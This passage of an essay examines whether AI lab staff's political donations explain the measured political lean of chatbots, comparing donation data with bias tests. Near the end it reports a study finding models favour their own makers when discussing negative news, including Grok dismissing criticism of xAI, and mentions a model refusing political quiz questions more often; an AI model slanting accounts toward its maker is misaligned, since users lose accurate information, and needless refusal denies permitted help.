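Party loyalty alone doesn't easily explain the donations of Jan Leike, who led Anthropic's Alignment Science team until May 2026. Transformer's tracker lists $100,000 from him to a Democratic super PAC allied with Public First and $100,000 to its Republican counterpart. He also gave $7,000 each to Mallory McMorrow and Abdul El-Sayed, Democrats running against each other for a Michigan Senate seat.

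Other gifts look more like attempts to gain access. *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026) reports that Brown's few earlier donations went to Democrats, starting with $35 to Bernie Sanders in 2016. His wife began giving to Republicans in April 2026, two months after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Shultz called the change "conveniently timed", though the couple have privately described themselves as allies of the Republican Party.

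Several Anthropic employees, some of them apparently liberal, also gave to Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator running for governor of Tennessee, during the same week in June. Shultz took this as a sign of a coordinated effort or a fundraiser. Six people at Google gave a total of $18,500 to the Republican senator Pete Ricketts, according to Transformer's tracker. One of them, the executive Kent Walker, gave $3,500 each to Ricketts and Haley Stevens, another Democrat in the Michigan race. Teso's research on corporate leaders suggests that senior people would make some donations of this kind.

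Employees' party affiliation is even harder to infer from donations to AnthroPAC, the corporate PAC that Anthropic set up in April 2026. Each employee may give up to $5,000 a year, and the PAC is meant to support candidates of both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). It had raised $119,019 when Transformer published its analysis in May, and the tracker now shows $360,074.

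The tracker lists more than 100 of its donors, including recruiters and sales staff as well as researchers. They include three policy staff who, according to Fox News, had worked for Republican politicians or administrations, and a colleague who once worked for the Democrat Jay Inslee. All four gave to the same committee, so a researcher could not use those gifts to distinguish their party backgrounds.

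Jan Stuckatz, a political scientist, studied a much larger group of donors by linking 1,691,790 contribution records from 2003 to 2016 with donations by their employers' PACs. Employees' donations correlated strongly with the party their employer favoured, according to *Employee Donations Mirror Employer's Political Leanings*, PoliSciData's summary of his 2022 study. The pattern varied by industry and occupation. The correlation could arise because people choose employers who share their politics, or because workers support politicians who are good for their employer. A gift would be a poor guide to the donor's own beliefs only in the second case.

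### The critics' reply

Critics can accept most of these corrections and still cite a large Democratic lean. Excluding investors and board members, Anthropic's employees gave 82% of their donations to Democrats. At Alphabet, removing the corporate PAC raises the Democratic share, and the Republicans' highest share in GovPredict's data, which go back to 2004, was 19% in 2010. Even Pardes and Burke's *Big Tech Moves (Slightly) to the Right*, which documented the Republican gains of 2022, described tech's donors as "still overwhelmingly liberal".

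AI regulation also cannot explain the older figures, because Google's employees gave overwhelmingly to Democrats in 2016, years before the fight over Bores and Wiener. They were not following Google's PAC either, which split its money about evenly between the parties. Personal political preference is the most likely explanation for most of those gifts.

Republican donors also seem rare among rank-and-file lab staff. Four of the six Google donors to Ricketts listed themselves as executives or vice-presidents. In the Anthropic data, every direct gift to a candidate went to a Democrat. The tracker's limited scope exaggerates this skew, since it leaves out Blackburn. Still, employees who cared only about AI safety could have given more to Republicans who shared their concerns.

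The critics' best point is about the donors' jobs. Most of the larger Anthropic donors in the tracker are researchers and engineers, including some who have led safety research. Many of the largest donors at OpenAI also appear to work on AI safety, according to Transformer. A few dozen such people might influence a model's answers more than thousands of colleagues in other jobs, but only if their partisan views affect their work on it.

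## Whether models lean the way their makers give

The critics' last premise is that the staff's politics passes into the models' answers, and it depends on tests of the models. Most tests find that the leading American chatbots lean left. The results are much less consistent on which company's models lean furthest, and any comparison with donations depends on that ranking.

### What the tests found

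The Washington Post's test is among the most useful because it covers several companies' 2026 models and reports the direction of their answers. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, asked six models more than two dozen political questions, limited each answer to 30 words and noted whether it contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones once. For example, it endorsed abolishing the electoral college and adopting single-payer health care.

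The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the same measure for the other models: 70% for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which presented both sides in all its other answers. Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built on "conservative principles", still gave only left-leaning arguments half the time.

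The scoring seems sound, since an AI classifier agreed with the reporter's labels in 98% of cases. The 30-word limit is a bigger problem, because a model may leave out a second side that it would include in a longer answer. Anthropic objected that the test did not reflect how most people use Claude, and OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings. The Decoder argued that some right-leaning positions conflict with the scientific consensus, so a model could score as left-leaning for being accurate. That cannot explain the answers on the electoral college or the death penalty, which depend largely on values.

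Schaul took the questions from a 2025 study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, which measured slant as users perceive it. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models made by eight companies. On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. They perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times as strong as in Google's, and the second strongest in models from Musk's xAI. Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. OpenAI and Google were at opposite ends in both this study and Schaul's test a year later, while DeepSeek went from near neutral to second place.

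Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) instead tested six models with 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair asking for help with the same topic from opposite political sides. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether both requests got equally good help. The scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% and 94% for the two Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. A low score does not show which side a model favours.

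Claude graded both its maker's models and their competitors, but GPT-5 agreed with its verdicts on individual pairs 92% of the time. Llama's score is the least certain. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most on Llama, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted neutral replies that did not do what the user had asked.

A model's political ranking can also change with the task. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 43 models with American politicians, judges and voters. The models voted on 1,221 bills as if they were members of the House of Representatives, and answered 46 policy questions from a national survey as if they were voters. The Chinese model GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative on the bills and among the most liberal on the survey, while the reverse was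 true of Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE. Grok models were on average the most conservative, but every model that took the survey fell on the Democratic side.

### The companies side by side

The table compares two of these tests with donations at five companies. The donation figures measure different things, so they show only which way each company's donations lean, not how strongly.

| Company | Staff donations | Owner, leaders or company | Left-only answers (Schaul) | Even-handedness (Anthropic) |
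| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 97–98% of gifts to Harris or Trump went to Harris, 2024 | $1 million to Trump's inauguration | 7% | 97% |
| Meta | 97% of gifts to Harris or Trump went to Harris, 2024 | $1 million to Trump's inauguration | Not tested | 66% |
| Anthropic | 82% of employees' donated dollars went to Democrats | Investors and board members gave mostly to Democrats | 43% | 94–95% |
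| OpenAI | $179,000 to two Democratic candidates, 2026 cycle | Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc. | 80% | 89% |
| xAI | No separate figure; staff at X, Tesla and SpaceX gave overwhelmingly to Democrats | Musk spent about $290 million backing Trump | 40% | 96% |

Neither kind of donation predicts the scores. Google's donors were among the most Democratic, yet Gemini gave the fewest one-sided answers. GPT-5.5 leaned furthest left, although OpenAI's president was a major donor to Trump's super PAC. Claude and Grok scored within three points of each other in Schaul's test, even though the largest donors connected with their makers supported opposite parties.

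Five companies would be too few to settle the question even if the columns had matched. With a sample that small, only a perfect match between two rankings would pass the usual two-sided test of statistical significance. The staffs also mostly lean the same way, so there is little variation to study. No published study appears to have correlated donations with measured lean, the political direction of a model's answers as scored by a stated test. Aldahoul and colleagues came closest by analyzing which features of a model predict its lean. They found that models from non-profit developers leaned more Democratic than those from companies.

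Critics can reply that what the companies share matters more than how they differ. If every American lab has a mostly Democratic staff, critics would expect nearly every model to lean left. DeepSeek and Gab's Arya are harder to explain this way, because DeepSeek's engineers in China are not part of the American donor pool and Gab set out to build a conservative model. But developers sometimes train new models on the output of older ones, which The Decoder suggests may explain Grok's left-leaning answers. If DeepSeek and Gab did this, their models could have picked up some of the American labs' slant.

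Differences within a single company are harder for critics to explain. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, ranked 20 chatbots by combining four measures:

- how closely their wording matched that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress
- the slant of their policy recommendations
- their tone about 290 public figures
- their scores on three political quizzes

All 20 models leaned left to some degree, but Google made both the least biased, a small model called Gemma, and the two most biased, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash.

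Model size may account for some of this. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave several open models the questions from a German tool that matches voters with parties. On their scale, where zero is the centre, the average lean to the left was 9% for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 22% for the largest models. Even among the Llama models, all built by Meta, the large ones leaned further left than the small ones. The pattern may not be general, since the tiny Llama 3.2 1B was one of the most liberal models when Aldahoul and colleagues tested models on congressional votes. However, it was also the only model whose answers often changed when they shuffled the options.

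### Grok, where the owner and the donors disagree

Musk's split with his companies' donors makes Grok a better test of whose politics matters. The Stanford raters' verdict in May 2025 suited neither Musk's politics nor his promises of an unbiased chatbot. He then intervened in public. In July 2025 Grok told a user that the biggest threat to Western civilisation was "misinformation and disinformation", and Musk replied, "Sorry for this idiotic response. Will fix in the morning." The next day's version answered "sub-replacement fertility rates", according to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*

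Brookings also cites a New York Times analysis in which Grok's answers moved to the right on more than half the questions between its May and July versions. In Brookings' own tests, Grok had shifted to the right on one political quiz, but another still classed it as an "establishment liberal". In Schaul's test in June 2026, Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones. On trans rights it took only the right-leaning side, which The Decoder noted was Musk's position.

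Grok differs more clearly from its competitors in other tests from 2026. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. The biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's leaned mainly right, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). In Sweden, researchers had six models write roughly 148,000 texts on 107 political issues. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that only Grok stood out, on migration, crime and gender. GPT's texts were mostly neutral, so its score in Schaul's test may not hold for other tasks or countries.

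In October 2026, the design studio Convovo asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 American races and told them not to hedge. Among answers that named a Democrat or a Republican, GPT chose the Democrat in 1,082 of 1,111 and Grok chose the Republican in 952 of 1,038 (Yam News, *AI也有政黨傾向？*, 2026). Local opinion had limited influence on these choices. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones (Bot Mutiny, *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds*, 2026).

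Some of Grok's preference may have come from its web search results during the test. These included posts on X in 41% of answers and a Christian conservative voter guide in 39%. When Convovo turned search off and supplied the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused to answer on all three attempts in 441 of the 479 races, compared with 43 for GPT. Because Convovo made both changes at once, the result does not isolate the effect of search. The test used the companies' developer interfaces, and the ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to answer the same question.

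The results suggest that Grok has moved toward Musk's politics and away from those of the employees at his companies who donate. Musk's public promise to change an answer makes his influence the most likely cause. At OpenAI, by contrast, GPT's choices resembled employees' donations much more than Brockman's. This does not show that the employees caused the lean, because Brockman may never have tried to change ChatGPT's politics, and a model could favour Democrats for reasons unrelated to how its makers vote.

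### Where a lean can enter

Different people make decisions at each stage of a model's development. A company's staff choose the text the model is first trained on. In post-training, staff and outside contractors provide example answers and rate the model's attempts. Staff also write the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, and decide how it searches the web.

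Wynton Hall blames the training text for the lean, and Brookings makes a related argument about Reddit, whose users lean left, and Wikipedia. But Aldahoul and colleagues found that much of the lean appeared during post-training. They gave the survey questions to three models before and after it. The models were mostly near the political centre before post-training, and all three were close to the average strong Democrat afterwards.

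Post-training moved Alibaba's Qwen 3.4 points to the left, Abu Dhabi's Falcon 2.9 and Meta's Llama 1.0, on a scale where strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2. American donation records would suggest the opposite order, though Llama had less room to move because it started further left. *We're Cooked!* (Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov, 2026) cites a similar result by Bladon and Bent, who traced much of models' bias about international conflicts to post-training.

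These before-and-after comparisons are weakened because models that have had only their first stage of training often answer incoherently. Rozado warns that this could make their lean look milder than it is. Aldahoul and colleagues had to drop a fourth model because it always chose the first option.

If post-training is the main source, the critics are looking at roughly the right stage. Rozado describes two experimental models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, and reports that further training on slanted text moved them in opposite directions. The people who choose the examples can therefore set a model's politics, but this doesn't show that staff at the large labs were guided by their own politics when choosing them. A company might also push a model to the left unintentionally by training it to avoid offending people.

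The raters are the least understood part of the process. Brookings recommends recruiting them from a wider range of political backgrounds but gives no figures on their current politics. Many work for contractors, so if their preferences cause the lean, a company's donation total omits donations from many of the people responsible for it.

Written rules give more evidence of what a company wanted. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained Claude, among other traits, to answer so that someone could neither identify it as "being a conservative nor liberal". Claude's system prompt also tells it to avoid unsolicited political opinions. Staff whose donations went mostly to Democrats wrote or approved these rules calling for neutrality, which counts against the charge of deliberate bias at Anthropic. Claude's 43% in Schaul's test suggests the rules do not fully control its short answers.

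New instructions or safeguards can quickly change how a model answers political questions. Harrison reports that people found the models' answers less biased when the researchers had instructed the models to be neutral. Brookings found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused political quiz questions far more often than Claude Sonnet 4 had, and suspected that new safeguards were the reason. The politics of Anthropic's staff probably changed little between the two releases.

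Companies also have commercial reasons to overrule their employees' preferences. In July 2025 Trump barred federal agencies from buying AI systems that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas" (Roytburg, 2025, *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*). Andrew Hall, one of the researchers behind the Stanford study, wrote in freesystems' *AI’s Political Architecture* that until better measures exist, technology executives are "effectively left to decide the ideological direction of these models themselves".

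### Company choices and private politics

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) found the clearest differences between models from different parts of the world, although its title sounds like direct support for the critics. The researchers asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, without mentioning ideology, and then asked each model how favourable its own description was. American models writing in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably, while Chinese models writing in Chinese described Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders more favourably.

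Among the American models, Gemini was the most favourable to figures associated with progressive values, and Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled Grok, while Meta's resembled Gemini, a grouping that employees' donations would not predict. Buyl and colleagues did not measure the politics of anyone who built the models or try to identify causes. Their results support the view that a model's country and company matter, but cannot separate the effect of a company's decisions from that of its employees' private beliefs.

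The pictures Gemini generated in 2024 are stronger evidence that staff culture influences models. They included Black Nazis, female popes and Asian women as knights. Block and Reingold reported that when asked whether Hitler or Musk was more dangerous, Gemini replied that the question was "complex and requires careful consideration". Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called its responses on race "unacceptable". Brookings suggests that Google may have overcorrected for racial bias in training. If so, someone at Google chose to make the correction but did not intend the absurd pictures.

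Sergey Brin denied that the lean was intended and said Google had not "fully understood why it leans left in many cases". His account is compatible with the former Google Brain researcher's view that the model reflected the people who trained it. Google's history makes that view more plausible. In 2017 the company fired James Damore, an engineer whose memo called it an "ideological echo chamber" and criticised its efforts to recruit women. If employees who disagree leave or keep quiet, fewer people remain to notice a slant. But the researcher's remark comes from one unnamed person and does not connect a particular picture to a particular decision.

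Gemini's later record weakens any simple link between the politics of a company's staff and those of its model. One Gemini model ranked among the most biased in Rozado's study, but a successor gave the fewest one-sided answers in Schaul's. In between, Google employees' donations went almost entirely to Harris. The two tests differ too much to show how much Gemini changed, but a company whose donors are overwhelmingly Democratic can evidently build a model that presents both sides.

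Models can also favour the companies that made them. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested how 21 models from seven companies discussed 206 negative news stories about those companies. On a scale where 1 would mean complete favouritism toward a model's own maker, xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Google's, Meta's and Alibaba's showed no detectable favouritism. One of the stories was a blog post about Grok consulting Musk's posts on X before answering questions about Israel and Gaza. Grok 4.3 replied "No changes needed" when asked how a reader should treat xAI in light of the post.

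Finke and Casper could not tell why this happens. A company might train its models to protect its reputation, or the models might develop the tendency on their own. They also suggest that a company could cause it by accident, for example by training on internal documents in which employees write warmly about their employer. That would resemble the unintended bias that Musk and the Google Brain researcher described, and such training could also pass on political attitudes if the documents contained them. This remains a hypothesis, and loyalty to an employer is different from loyalty to a party. If models automatically picked up employees' attitudes, Google's and Meta's models would probably show some of the same favouritism.
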